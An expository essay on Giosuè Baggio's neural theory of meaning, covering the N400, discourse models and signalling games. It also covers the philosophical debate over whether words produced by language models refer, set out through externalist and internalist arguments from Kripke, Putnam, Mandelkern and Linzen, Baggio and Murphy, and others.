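# Giosuè Baggio's theory of meaning in the brain and what it implies about language models

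## The dispute over whether a language model's words refer

Giosuè Baggio is a cognitive scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) who studies how minds, brains and computers process linguistic meaning. In his 2018 book *Meaning in the Brain*, he argues that the brain constructs meaning through three semantic systems rather than finding it in the words it receives. In 2024, he and Elliot Murphy, of the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, applied premises from the same tradition to a dispute about language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. The dispute is over whether a name produced by a model refers to anyone.

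Much fact-checking of language models depends on whether their words refer. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, imagine a model that writes a partly inaccurate biography of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Suppose it contains the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna". The sentence looks false, because Peano taught in Turin. But if "Peano" in the model's output refers to nobody, the sentence isn't about anyone. It could be false only under a reader's interpretation, and another reader might interpret it differently.

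Reference is the relation between an expression, or a speaker using it, and the thing it picks out. "Peano" refers to Peano, and "water" to water. Meaning involves more than reference. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) points out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, assuming that every animal with one organ has the other, yet the phrases differ in meaning. A speaker can also refer to something other than what their words refer to. Someone who sees Smith across the garden, mistakes him for Jones and says "Jones is raking the leaves" is talking about Smith, although the name refers to Jones. The dispute over language models was at first about whether their words refer, and it left aside whether the model itself can refer to anything.

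### Externalism: chains of use and Twin Earth

According to an older theory, descriptivism, a name refers to whoever best fits the description that the speaker associates with it. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke recalls that he first stopped believing that descriptions give the meaning of names, and then began to doubt that they even determine whom a name refers to. His best-known counterexample concerns Kurt Gödel, who proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no workable set of axioms yields all its truths). Most people who know Gödel's name know only this about him. If Gödel had in fact stolen the proof from a colleague, Schmidt, descriptivism would imply that these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke concluded that they would still be talking about Gödel, and would have a false belief about him.

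Kripke proposed that a chain of use connects people who say "Gödel" to Gödel himself. Parents name a baby, people who know the child use the name, and others pick it up from them. Kripke's example is a speaker who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but could not tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist of the time. This speaker's "Feynman" still refers to Feynman, because the name was passed from speaker to speaker in a chain that began with him. Holton's (2005) lecture notes on Kripke include a condition on each link, which is that whoever learns the name must intend to use it for the same person as the previous speaker did. A machine might conceivably fail this condition even if the chain is unbroken.

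Putnam made a similar case for words that name kinds of stuff. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H2O. It fills their lakes and taps, tastes the same as water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, Oscar on Earth has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and feelings. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O, while his duplicate's applies to XYZ. Since their psychology is identical, the difference must come from the liquid that each community has been calling "water".

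Putnam also gives an example without science fiction. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees were the same. His "elm" still applied to elms and his "beech" to beeches, partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who can tell the trees apart. Putnam concluded that "meanings" just "ain't in the head".

These cases support externalism, the view that what at least some expressions refer to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the history of a word's use. This is a fairly weak claim. The evidence for it consists largely of judgements about invented cases, and those judgements are less uniform than philosophers once assumed. In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues put versions of the Gödel story to ordinary speakers and found that their answers varied considerably. Later experiments fixed some of the flaws that critics found in this one.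 Cohnitz and Haukioja (2013), in *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, report that philosophers of language have still largely accepted externalism, but disagree about whether ordinary speakers' intuitions count as evidence.

### Internalism and meta-internalism

Internalism is the view that structures and processes in the speaker's mind or brain fix meaning. Its most influential defender is Noam Chomsky, who holds that linguistics should study the I-language, the linguistic system in one person's mind, rather than a shared language like English. Two people can talk to each other because their I-languages overlap enough. The philosopher Paul Pietroski builds on this view and argues that meanings are instructions for assembling concepts. The word "water" gives a hearer instructions for forming a thought, but these need not determine which liquids the word is true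 of. Because Pietroski denies that meanings determine what words apply to, he can hold that meanings are in the head whatever Oscar's "water" turns out to be.

One can also accept everything Putnam says about Oscar and still hold that the mind determines how words refer. Cohnitz and Haukioja do this by separating what a word refers to from why it refers in that way. What "water" applies to depends partly on hidden chemical structure, whereas what "bachelor" applies to depends on the properties people associate with the word. Cohnitz and Haukioja attribute this difference to how speakers treat the two words. Speakers are ready to stop calling a sample "water" if it turns out to have the wrong structure. On this view, called meta-internalism, a speaker's mental states determine how an expression refers and which theory of reference is true of it, even if the referent depends on outside facts.

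They argue for it by imagining a people who speak "Frenglish". These people use names exactly as descriptivism predicts, interpret one another's names in the same way, and give the descriptivist answer when told the Gödel story. Suppose that something outside their minds could still make Kripke's theory true of their names. Many of their sentences would then be false, or would be about people who have nothing to do with the conversation, yet they would go on exchanging information without trouble. Facts about reference that were so independent of the speakers would not help explain how they communicate, and Cohnitz and Haukioja think explaining communication is a large part of what a theory of reference is for.

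A radical version of meta-internalism, Chomskian in spirit, holds that unconscious representations of a semantic theory in the speaker's brain determine which theory of reference holds for the speaker's words. Cohnitz and Haukioja reject this version. They consider a Martian who uses and interprets names just as humans do, but with quite different internal machinery. The radical version implies that a different theory of reference holds for the Martian's names, which seems to miss what matters about them. They defend a moderate version, in which the speaker's dispositions to apply and interpret words determine the theory, whatever wiring produces those dispositions. The choice between the two versions matters for anything that uses words without a human brain. Cohnitz and Haukioja (2025) later defended meta-internalism at book length in *Foundations for metasemantics*. Haukioja is a colleague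 of Baggio's at NTNU, and the two have published together on words like "water".

### Learning from form alone

A language model learns to predict text that has been split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Baggio and Murphy give the example of "motionlessness", which the software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits into "motion" and "lessness". In training, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the model produces one likely token after another. Neither process brings the model into contact with a beech tree or with Peano.

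Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, drew a sceptical conclusion from this. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intention, something a speaker wants to convey by using e. Understanding means recovering i from e. A system trained only on form receives the expressions but never the intentions paired with them, so Bender and Koller argue that it has no way to learn which intentions go with which expressions.

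Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies to A, then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing, but it doesn't know which objects "coconut" and "rope" stand for. Then a bear attacks A, who asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller think more eavesdropping would not have changed this, since it would only have supplied more form. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from data that contain more than form, such as text paired with photographs.

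### Luke and the ants

A closely related argument concerns reference in particular: models receive only strings of symbols, and strings of symbols do not determine what they refer to, so a model's words cannot refer. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, both at New York University, use externalism to reject the last step.

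They begin with an example in which ants at a picnic happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but he has still said something about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. An onlooker can read a message into their trail, as people once read omens into the flight of an eagle, but that meaning comes from the onlooker.

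Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because he took the word from a community whose use of it traces back to the man. The ants' trail has no such history. Luke's knowledge does not explain this difference, because in Mandelkern and Linzen's example he knows almost nothing about Peano. He had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that wrongly credited him with the incompleteness proof. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel instead. He has never met Peano and could not tell the two men apart.

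Now a model trains on the same one-sentence article and outputs the same false sentence. The argument about the model's word "Peano" goes like this:

1. A use of a word can refer to something even if the user has no substantive beliefs about it, no experience of it and no ability to recognise it. What the use needs is the right kind of causal and historical chain back to the thing.
2. The strings in a model's training text come with such histories. People wrote "Peano" in those texts to talk about Peano.
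3. If a model belongs to the speech community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano, the chain extends to the model's own uses of the name.
4. Current models look as though they belong, since they converse in linguistically ordinary ways, and the most obvious reasons for shutting them out are not convincing.

Conclusion: "Peano" in a model's output plausibly refers to Peano.

The model does not need to know the word's history or have any access to it for the word to refer. Luke is wrong about the history of his own word, and his word still refers. Mandelkern and Linzen are answering a different question from Bender and Koller. In a 2023 preprint of their article, they write that Bender and Koller deny that a model can learn the relation between forms and meanings, while they themselves ask whether its words refer. Both sides could be right, because the octopus might never learn what "coconut"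 stands for and still send messages in which the word stands for coconuts.

The argument depends mostly on whether models belong to the speech community, and Mandelkern and Linzen consider several reasons to think they don't. One is that a member may have to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". They see no great obstacle there, because language models learn connections between words. Another is that a speaker's intentions may have to settle which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, as with "kiwi" in "Kim won't eat the kiwi". But the surrounding text can often settle that, and researchers have found that the internal vectors of BERT, an earlier language model, form separate clusters for the different senses of a word.

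Another difficulty is what a speaker must intend in order to refer. If Luke had to intend "Peano" for whoever fits his beliefs, he would be referring to Gödel, so that requirement is too strong. It seems reasonable to require only that the speaker intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as the community does. Small children meet this requirement even though they can't say anything about reference, while ants do not meet it. Mandelkern and Linzen call models a much harder case. One could argue that intending requires consciousness, a grasp of other minds, or goals of one's own, and that models lack these. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open and ask only that nobody hold models to a higher standard than children.

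They close with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined the speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. If so, isolation from the world does not by itself prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who evidently wants to get out, so his case does not help settle whether a model can intend anything.

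Mandelkern and Linzen offer this as a starting point, with "no claim to a decisive argument" that models' words refer. They say they cannot settle the tricky question of whether the chain from Peano to a model's "Peano" is of the right kind. They also allow that models might fall outside the speech community and that their words might refer in some other way, as Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have argued. Baggio and Murphy describe Mandelkern and Linzen's answer as a cautious "yes".

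## The theory in Meaning in the Brain

In *Meaning in the Brain*, Baggio argues that when people read or listen to someone talk, their eyes and ears take in only shapes and sounds. The brain's systems for meaning and grammar then construct the meaning so quickly that people don't notice the process, and the meaning seems to arrive with the words.

*Meaning in the Brain* gives an ambitious account of how the brain gets from seeing a word to understanding it. Baggio develops a neural theory of each of three semantic systems. Relational semantics links word meanings to each other and to their context. Interpretive semantics builds a model of what a sentence or discourse describes. Evolutionary semantics lets people learn meanings, coordinate on them and pass them on. Baggio aims to explain a large body of brain-recording results that had accumulated without a theory to connect them.

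### Relational semantics and the N400

The book begins with a problem from vision research. Different parts of the visual cortex respond to colour, shape and motion, yet someone watching a red ball roll past sees a single object, so something must bind these features together. Language raises the same problem over time, because the words of a sentence arrive one by one and the first is gone before the last arrives. The brain has to keep the earlier meanings and join each new one to them.

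Much of the evidence on how it does this comes from the N400, a negative shift in the brain's electrical signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it in 1980, using electrodes on the scalp and sentences with odd words in them. In "The officer shot the man with a moon", the word "moon" produces a larger N400 than "gun" would. Words that aren't absurd can have the same effect. In "Jenny put the sweet in her pocket after the lesson", "pocket" produces a larger N400 than "mouth" would. Words that clash with earlier sentences in a story, or with what the reader knows about the world, also produce a larger N400. Every content word evokes some N400, and its size depends on how well the word fits the context.

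Baggio and Peter Hagoort (2011), in *The balance between memory and unification in semantics*, explain the N400 as the product of two components. Memory stores what a person knows about words, and Unification combines this information into new structures. Hagoort (2013), in *MUC (Memory, Unification, Control) and beyond*, retells the account as a cycle:

1. An incoming word activates neurons in temporal and parietal cortex, towards the side and back of the brain, that represent its meaning.
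2. Activity spreads locally to neighbouring neurons that represent related meanings.
3. Signals also travel over long-distance fibres to the inferior frontal gyrus, where neurons keep firing and so maintain the context while the new meaning joins it.
4. The frontal neurons send signals back to temporal cortex, which becomes active a second time.

The N400 reflects one round of this cycle. After "The officer shot the man with a", the context has already activated many of the neurons that "gun" would activate, so the word adds little activity. "Moon" activates mostly neurons that the context has not, so the electrodes record a larger N400.

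Scalp electrodes are poor at showing where in the brain a signal comes from. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical Dynamics of Semantic Processing during Sentence Comprehension*, therefore combined them with a technique that detects brain activity with light. Their participants read sentences with expected or unexpected last words. A left temporal area responded first, between 128 and 192 milliseconds after the word. During the N400, the same temporal area was active again, along with frontal areas. A cycle from temporal to frontal cortex and back would produce this order, but the order alone doesn't show that the frontal activity caused the second temporal response, or what either area was computing.

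### Retrieving a word or combining it

*A time and place for language comprehension* describes a rival account, in which the size of the N400 reflects how easily a word's conceptual information is retrieved from long-term memory. On this account, the N400 has nothing to do with combining meanings. For example, "gun" is easier to retrieve than "moon" after "officer" and "shot". Most of the classic results fit both accounts, because a word that suits its context is usually easier both to retrieve and to combine.

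The two accounts differ on sentences like "The hearty meal was devouring the kids". Meals don't devour anyone, so if the N400 measured the difficulty of combining meanings, "devouring" should produce a large one. Researchers instead found a P600, a later positive shift that they had mostly associated with grammatical problems. Several proposed that the brain has a separate semantic stream that makes little use of grammar. Because kids do devour meals, this stream would detect no problem. Harm Brouwer and colleagues reviewed five models of this type and concluded that none could account for all the relevant data. They blamed the assumption that the N400 reflects combination. In their alternative, "meal" makes "devour" easy to retrieve, which keeps the N400 small, and the P600 appears when the reader tries to fit the word into an interpretation. Venhuizen and Brouwer (2025) continue to develop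 this alternative, which they call Retrieval-Integration theory, in *Two Models of Meaning*.

Baggio's answer draws on sentences whose meaning goes beyond their words. In *Coercion and compositionality*, Baggio, Choma and colleagues (2010) compared "The journalist began the article" with "The journalist wrote the article". The reader of "began the article" has to supply an activity that the sentence doesn't mention, such as writing. Sentences with "began" evoked a negative shift that lasted longer than a standard N400. The noun is the same in both sentences, which suggests that the extra brain activity came from building the unmentioned event.

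This is some evidence that the brain combines meanings in ways that grammar does not determine. It is weaker evidence about the N400, because "wrote" may make "article" easier to retrieve than "began" does, and readers might also retrieve "writing" from memory. The shift also lasted unusually long, so it might have been a different response from the N400.

In *Compositionality in a parallel architecture for language processing*, Baggio (2021) later set out an architecture with two streams, one that follows syntax and one that can generate meanings without it. Only the first stream has to obey the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a phrase depends only on its parts and how grammar combines them. The second stream could explain why "devouring" produces no large N400, but Brouwer and colleagues reject this kind of explanation. In *Modeling meaning composition from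 formalism to mechanism*, Martin and Baggio (2019) acknowledge that researchers do not yet have a mechanistic model of how brains compose meanings.

The book's main thesis would still hold if Brouwer and colleagues are right, because they also think that the brain constructs an interpretation. They disagree with Baggio about which signal reflects that construction. His detailed account of relational semantics would be harder to defend.

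### Interpretive semantics: the unfinished letter

A reader could link "girl", "write" and "letter" without settling whether the girl finished her letter. To work that out, the reader needs a discourse model, a mental representation of the people, things and events that a text describes. The book treats discourse models as stable states of the cortex. Baggio had worked on this idea for years, and Baggio, van Lambalgen and Hagoort tested a version of it in *Computing and recomputing discourse models* (2008).

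They started from a puzzle about sentences such as "The girl was writing a letter". A finished letter is the goal of writing a letter, so it is part of the phrase's meaning. Yet someone can add, without contradicting themselves, that she never finished it. Semanticists call this the imperfective paradox.

Baggio and colleagues propose that a reader first builds a minimal model, the simplest structure in which the story is true. The reader assumes that there are no obstacles unless the story or background knowledge supplies one. Given "The girl was writing a letter", the first model contains a complete letter, because a letter is finite and the girl will eventually finish it if nothing stops her. This inference is non-monotonic, which means that further information can cancel it. If the sentence continues "when her friend spilled coffee on the paper", the reader has to recompute the model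 without the complete letter. If the coffee lands on the tablecloth instead, the reader only has to add the accident to the existing model.

The experiment combined these two endings with two beginnings, "writing a letter" and "writing letters". "Writing letters" has no particular letter as its goal, and the girl may already have finished a few, so the coffee should not cancel anything. Twenty-four Dutch speakers read 160 such stories, mixed with 160 others, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The critical sentence appeared one word at a time, every 600 milliseconds. Dutch puts the verb at the end of the "when" clause ("when her friend coffee on the paper spilled"), so readers learned what had happened to the paper only at the last word. They then chose between two statements, that the girl had written a letter (or "one or more letters") or that she had written none.

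| What the girl was doing | Where the coffee went | Average "no letter" answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | Tablecloth | 4.1 |
| Writing letters | Paper | 5.8 |
| Writing a letter | Tablecloth | 9.6 |
| Writing a letter | Paper | 18.1 |

In the recordings, "tablecloth" produced a larger N400 than "paper" with both beginnings, presumably because it has less to do with writing. The N400 did not differ at the final verb, "spilled". But when the girl was writing a letter and the coffee hit the paper, a longer negative shift appeared over the front of the head, starting about 400 milliseconds after the verb and lasting about another 400. With "writing letters", paper and tablecloth produced no detectable difference at the verb.

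The shift also tended to be larger in participants who more often concluded that there was no letter (r = −0.415, p = 0.043; the correlation is negative because a larger shift means a lower voltage). The theory predicted this, but the correlation is modest and comes from only 24 people. Baggio and colleagues also tested the effect of the coffee separately for "a letter" and "letters", but they do not report a direct test of whether it was larger for "a letter", which would have been stronger evidence. Even when the coffee hit the paper, participants chose "no letter" less than half the time, so many apparently thought the letter survived.

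The shift might instead reflect surprise, because readers expected the letter to get finished. Baggio and colleagues reply that surprise requires revising an earlier commitment, so this explanation also involves recomputation. Readers could also leave the matter open until the end of the sentence. But coffee on a tablecloth is no evidence that anyone finished a letter, and participants still chose "has written a letter" in about three-quarters of those cases. If they drew this conclusion without evidence at the end of the sentence, it is hard to see why they would have waited until then. Baggio and colleagues concede that having to answer a question after every story may have prompted inferences that people skip in ordinary reading. They also say that their theory is not the only one the data support.

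Baggio and colleagues connect minimal models to the brain through recurrent neural networks, in which units feed activity back to one another. Activity in such a network can settle into a stable pattern, which can represent a minimal model. Adding coffee on the tablecloth only activates some new units, but adding coffee on the paper also requires the network to switch off the units for the complete letter, which takes extensive changes to their connections. Neurons in prefrontal cortex can keep themselves firing through such feedback, so recomputing the model there might produce a voltage shift over the front of the head. They leave open whether biologically realistic networks can compute minimal models.

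### Evolutionary semantics: two lanterns

None of this explains why one person's words lead another to build a similar model. Baggio uses signalling games to explain this, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In one of Lewis's examples, the sexton of a Boston church could see whether British soldiers were coming by land or by sea, and could hang one or two lanterns in the church tower. Paul Revere could see only the lanterns, and had to warn people which way the soldiers were coming.

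Suppose that the two routes are equally likely, and that the sexton and Revere have agreed on nothing. A strategy for the sexton assigns a number of lanterns to each route, which gives four strategies. A strategy for Revere assigns a warning to each number of lanterns, which gives four more. For a sexton's strategy σ and a strategy ρ for Revere, the success rate is

½ × [ρ(σ(land)) = land] + ½ × [ρ(σ(sea)) = sea],

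where each bracket counts as 1 if the equation in it is true and 0 otherwise. There are 16 pairs of strategies:

| Sexton's strategy | Revere: one means land, two mean sea | Revere: one means sea, two mean land | Revere: always warn of land | Revere: always warn of sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| One for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
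| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of strategies always succeed, two always fail and the other 12 succeed half the time, which is no better than ignoring the lanterns. One lantern is inherently no better a sign of land than of sea, since the two perfect pairs are mirror images. But once the players reach a perfect pair, either would do worse by changing strategy alone, so the code tends to stay in place. In this way, one lantern can come to mean that the soldiers are coming by land, even though the players began without a shared code.

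They can get there by trial and error if they play repeatedly. If their pair always fails, one player can fix it by switching to the opposite code. But they can get stuck in four of the 16 pairs. For example, if the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always warns of land, neither can improve matters alone.

The game is limited as a theory of meaning because it assumes that the players want the same outcome and can already tell land from sea. It explains how two people come to share a signal for a distinction, but not how they came to draw it. Baggio has also studied such games in experiments, including some in which successive generations of players pass on an artificial language or a set of melodies.

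### In what sense the theory is internalist

Philosophers and linguists have often used formal semantics to describe how language relates to the world. In the encyclopedia entry *Meaning*, Baggio (2025) explains that such a theory maps "yellow" to the set of yellow things, and "yellow ball" to the set of things that are both yellow and balls. These functions and sets make up a model, relative to which sentences are true or false. "Engines emit CO2" is true in a model where "engines" refers to fossil-fuel motors and false in one where it refers to electric motors. Baggio keeps the mathematics but uses it to describe what a mind computes. The model becomes a representation in the reader's head, where the story about the letter can be true even if the girl never existed.

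Baggio treats reference in a similar way. His book has a section on referential processing in the brain, which an experiment reported in a 1999 paper helps illustrate. *Early referential context effects in sentence processing* (Van Berkum, Brown and Hagoort, 1999) had participants read stories that mentioned either one girl or two, then a sentence beginning "David told the girl that". With two girls in the story, "the girl" was ambiguous, and the readers' brains responded differently within 280 milliseconds of the noun. Since the girls existed only in the story, the readers must have been looking for the girl in their discourse models. In this sense, Baggio's theory moves reference into the reader's mind, where a phrase picks out something in a model of the story.

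"Peano" differs from "the girl" because there really was a Peano. An externalist will want to know what connects the Peano in a reader's discourse model to the man who taught in Turin. The brain experiments don't show this, and an externalist could accept every result in this section. Putnam's Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth would produce the same N400s and build the same discourse models, even if one was referring to H2O and the other to XYZ.

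Baggio accepts that outside facts matter. In the 2025 entry, he agrees that "water" refers to H2O even for speakers who know no chemistry, and adds that people's actual use of the word also depends on where a liquid comes from and what they do with it. The entry then states that the brain ultimately learns and represents all these aspects of meaning. That can't be quite right for Oscar in 1750, whose brain represented nothing about H2O, though it could have represented a readiness to apply "water" to whatever the stuff in the lakes turned out to be. On this reading, Baggio's position is close to the meta-internalism of Cohnitz and Haukioja, which also lets outside facts help determine the referent.

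The signalling game also involves the outside world. Whether a code works depends on where the soldiers are, which nobody could find out by examining only the sexton's and Revere's strategies. An internalist can reply that the strategies are still in two heads, and that the soldiers only affect which strategies survive.

Baggio and Murphy cite the book in support of a stronger internalism, including the idea that a meaningful word is an internal algorithm, or intension, which marks on a page merely trigger. They also list it among the works they believe have thoroughly undermined the view that causal history grounds reference. The experiment with the letter fits the idea that words prompt a reader to build and revise a model. But it has no bearing on whether causal history grounds reference, so Baggio and Murphy need separate arguments against that view.

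## Baggio and Murphy's argument that language models do not refer

Baggio and Murphy posted their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as a preprint in May 2024, and *Computational Linguistics* published it in 2026. Most of the preprint's argument rests on three premises:

1. Causal history can at most explain what names and natural kind terms (words like "water", for kinds found in nature) refer to. It cannot explain words like "democracy", "here" or "us".
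2. Words are instructions to cognitive systems in the mind and have no direct connection to things in the world.
3. People refer, and words do not. People can refer because they have intentions and models of the world, and language models lack the mental structures this takes.

Conclusion: neither language models nor their words can refer.

Baggio and Murphy cite *Meaning in the Brain* five times in their preprint, always for general premises, such as that facts about the mind and brain explain how words refer, or that people can communicate because their I-languages overlap. None of the five citations concerns the N400 or the three semantic systems, so someone who rejects Baggio's account of the N400 could still accept the whole argument.

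### "Democracy", "here" and "us"

Mandelkern and Linzen's main examples are "Peano" and "water". Baggio and Murphy reply that all words have causal histories, but many of those histories do not lead back to an object. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but they think the histories of "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" lead back to concepts that organise what people know, feel and do.

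"Here" and "us" raise a different problem, because what they refer to changes with the speaker. "Here" usually refers to the place where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. "Us" and "them" depend on whom the speaker has in mind, and Baggio and Murphy hold that a model cannot have anyone in mind. A model might learn to predict what a speaker with certain intentions would say next, but Baggio and Murphy distinguish this from having intentions. They conclude that externalism applies to "an important but narrow class of expressions".

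This limits Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion but does not refute it. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, then at least some of the model's words refer. The limit still matters for fact-checking, because "Peano taught in Bologna" can be false only if "taught" also means something, and a theory of names does not explain how it does.

Sometimes the surrounding text can indicate what a pronoun refers to without appeal to the speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the example "Sita dropped the plate. It shattered", where "it" most naturally refers to the plate. But they also consider "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will take "she" to be Maya, though it could easily be Sita if she needs her red glasses to see that far. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only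 the speaker's intention can settle who "she" refers to, so if a model without intentions produced these sentences, nothing would settle it.

### The emperor of Kansas and two men hunting each other

To support the idea that words are instructions, Baggio and Murphy use the sentence "The previous emperor of Kansas is about to announce their new mixtape." Kansas has never had an emperor, so the phrase "the previous emperor of Kansas" refers to nobody, but people still understand the sentence. On the internalist account, they understand it because the words connect to states of their model of the world, which can contain an emperor of Kansas.

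An externalist can agree with all of this, because externalism allows phrases that refer to nothing. The example also contains the name "Kansas", and the sentence can't be true because Kansas, a real place, has had no emperors.

The other example, which draws on Pietroski's work, has John and James hunting each other. Both of these sentences could describe what happened:

- John chased James athletically but not skilfully.
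- James chased John unathletically but skilfully.

Many semanticists treat adverbs as descriptions of events. On this treatment, "James chased John skilfully" means that there was an event e for which

chase(e) ∧ agent(e, James) ∧ patient(e, John) ∧ skilful(e).

If the whole hunt was a single event, h, then the first sentence implies that h was not skilful and the second implies that it was, which cannot both be true. Baggio and Murphy conclude that the sentences reflect peculiarities of human cognition more than properties of the outside world. They ask what the causal history of a word like "skilful" could possibly lead back to.

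The contradiction depends on there being only one event. An externalist could count two, John's chase of James and James's chase of John, which happened in the same place at the same time. Or the externalist could say that there was one event and that skill belongs to a person's part in it. If skilful(e, x) means that x acted skilfully in e, the sentences imply ¬skilful(h, John) and skilful(h, James), which are consistent. Neither man has contradictory properties, since John is the athletic one and James is the skilful one.

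Both solutions add structure that nobody could see by watching the chase, which gives some support to the view that the mind supplies that structure. But the example is about adverbs, so it gives no reason to doubt that a chain of use connects the name "John" to John.

### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Baggio and Murphy have a better argument from meta-internalism. They say that even if what "water" refers to depends on facts outside the mind, facts about the mind must explain why the word refers in the way it does. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, provides some support for this without using internalist premises.

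Ostertag argues against "naïve externalism", the view that a word's history is enough to determine what it refers to. He relies on a theory of explanation according to which "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?", and a good answer has to cite a difference between the two. The history of the word "water" can explain why it refers on Earth to H2O rather than XYZ, because only H2O was part of that history. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Whenever people called some H2O "water", there was oxygen in it, so the history is the same for both.

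One possible solution is for ordinary speakers to defer to chemists, who reserve "water" for pure H2O in their scientific work. Ostertag replies that chemists do not use the word so consistently. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water. Another, running an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes (heavier or lighter versions of an element), may need something more specific. And if speakers have to defer to the right experts in the right contexts, the explanation includes facts about speakers as well as history.

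Someone could object that an explanation doesn't have to rule out every alternative. Ostertag answers that saying the word traces back to H2O explains little once everyone knows it also traces back to oxygen.

How speakers treat the word could explain the difference. They would refuse to call a tank of pure oxygen "water", for example. Meta-internalists appeal to facts like this, which do not automatically exclude language models. In the moderate version that Cohnitz and Haukioja defend, speakers' dispositions matter, whatever machinery produces them. A text-only model has at most some of these dispositions, since it can apply "water" only to samples that someone describes. Baggio and Murphy go further, holding that even meta-internalism does not fit language models, because the models lack the cognitive systems that give human words their meaning. If their objection is to the machinery itself,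 it requires something like the radical version of meta-internalism, which Cohnitz and Haukioja reject.

### Luke, the ants and a virus

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that people refer and words do not. Baggio and Murphy apply this idea to two examples with the same wording, Luke's text message about Peano and the ants' trail. A reader's language faculty gets exactly the same data from both. The reader treats them differently because they suspect that Luke meant something by his message, though for all they know, a virus on the phone produced it.

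But this only shows that readers can be wrong about where a message came from. A forged banknote that looks exactly like a real one is still a forgery because of its origin. Baggio and Murphy also say that Luke told the reader something only if he had a communicative intention. That intention is in Luke's head, so the difference between his message and the trail can't lie entirely in the reader's head.

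They also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, yet as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that such a model would have no philosophical significance. Externalists can welcome this example, because even if the two models wrote the same sentence about Peano, only the Wikipedia model would have got the name from people who were talking about him.

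The claim that words do not refer needs qualification too. Philosophers distinguish speaker's reference from semantic reference. In the example of the man raking leaves, the speaker's reference is to Smith and the semantic reference is to Jones. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues only that names in a model's output have semantic reference. If Koch is right, Strawson's point about speakers does not settle whether a model's words refer.

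### Can a model's design replace an intention?

Koch assumes that models have no mental states. This makes his task harder, because Kripke required each new user of a name to intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition, so their "Napoleon" does not refer to the emperor.

Koch suggests that people do not need this intention every time they use a name. They use familiar names automatically, so it seems enough that they do not intend to change the reference. When someone first learns a name, though, something has to ensure that they will go on using it as others do. Koch argues that a model's design does this for the model, as an intention does for people. Developers build models to use words as the training texts use them, and a model without intentions cannot decide to name an aardvark "Napoleon". Reference can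 therefore pass from the training texts to the output without the model intending it.

The philosopher Mitchell Green objected to Koch's claim that models are built to use words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Green argued that models build numerical representations from statistics about words, which does not appear to be how people learn language, and that people also use words to apologise, to warn and to describe a red beach ball in front of them. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that his claim concerns what developers designed models to do, not how models do it, and that a person who could not apologise could still refer to someone by name.

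Green thinks J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act offers an easier way to show that models' words refer. He describes a phatic act as producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. If Green said "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means in Swahili, but treated "mbwa" as a noun and "anabweka" as a verb, "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same sentence, it would not form words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings.

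Koch objects that Austin required a speaker to produce words *as* words of a particular language, which takes an intention. He also imagines making up the name "Buguhajorishka" when somebody really has that name. Green's view seems to imply that he would be referring to this stranger, which is implausible. This is a good objection to the idea that grammar alone is enough for reference. Koch's own account avoids the problem because no chain connects the invented name to the stranger.

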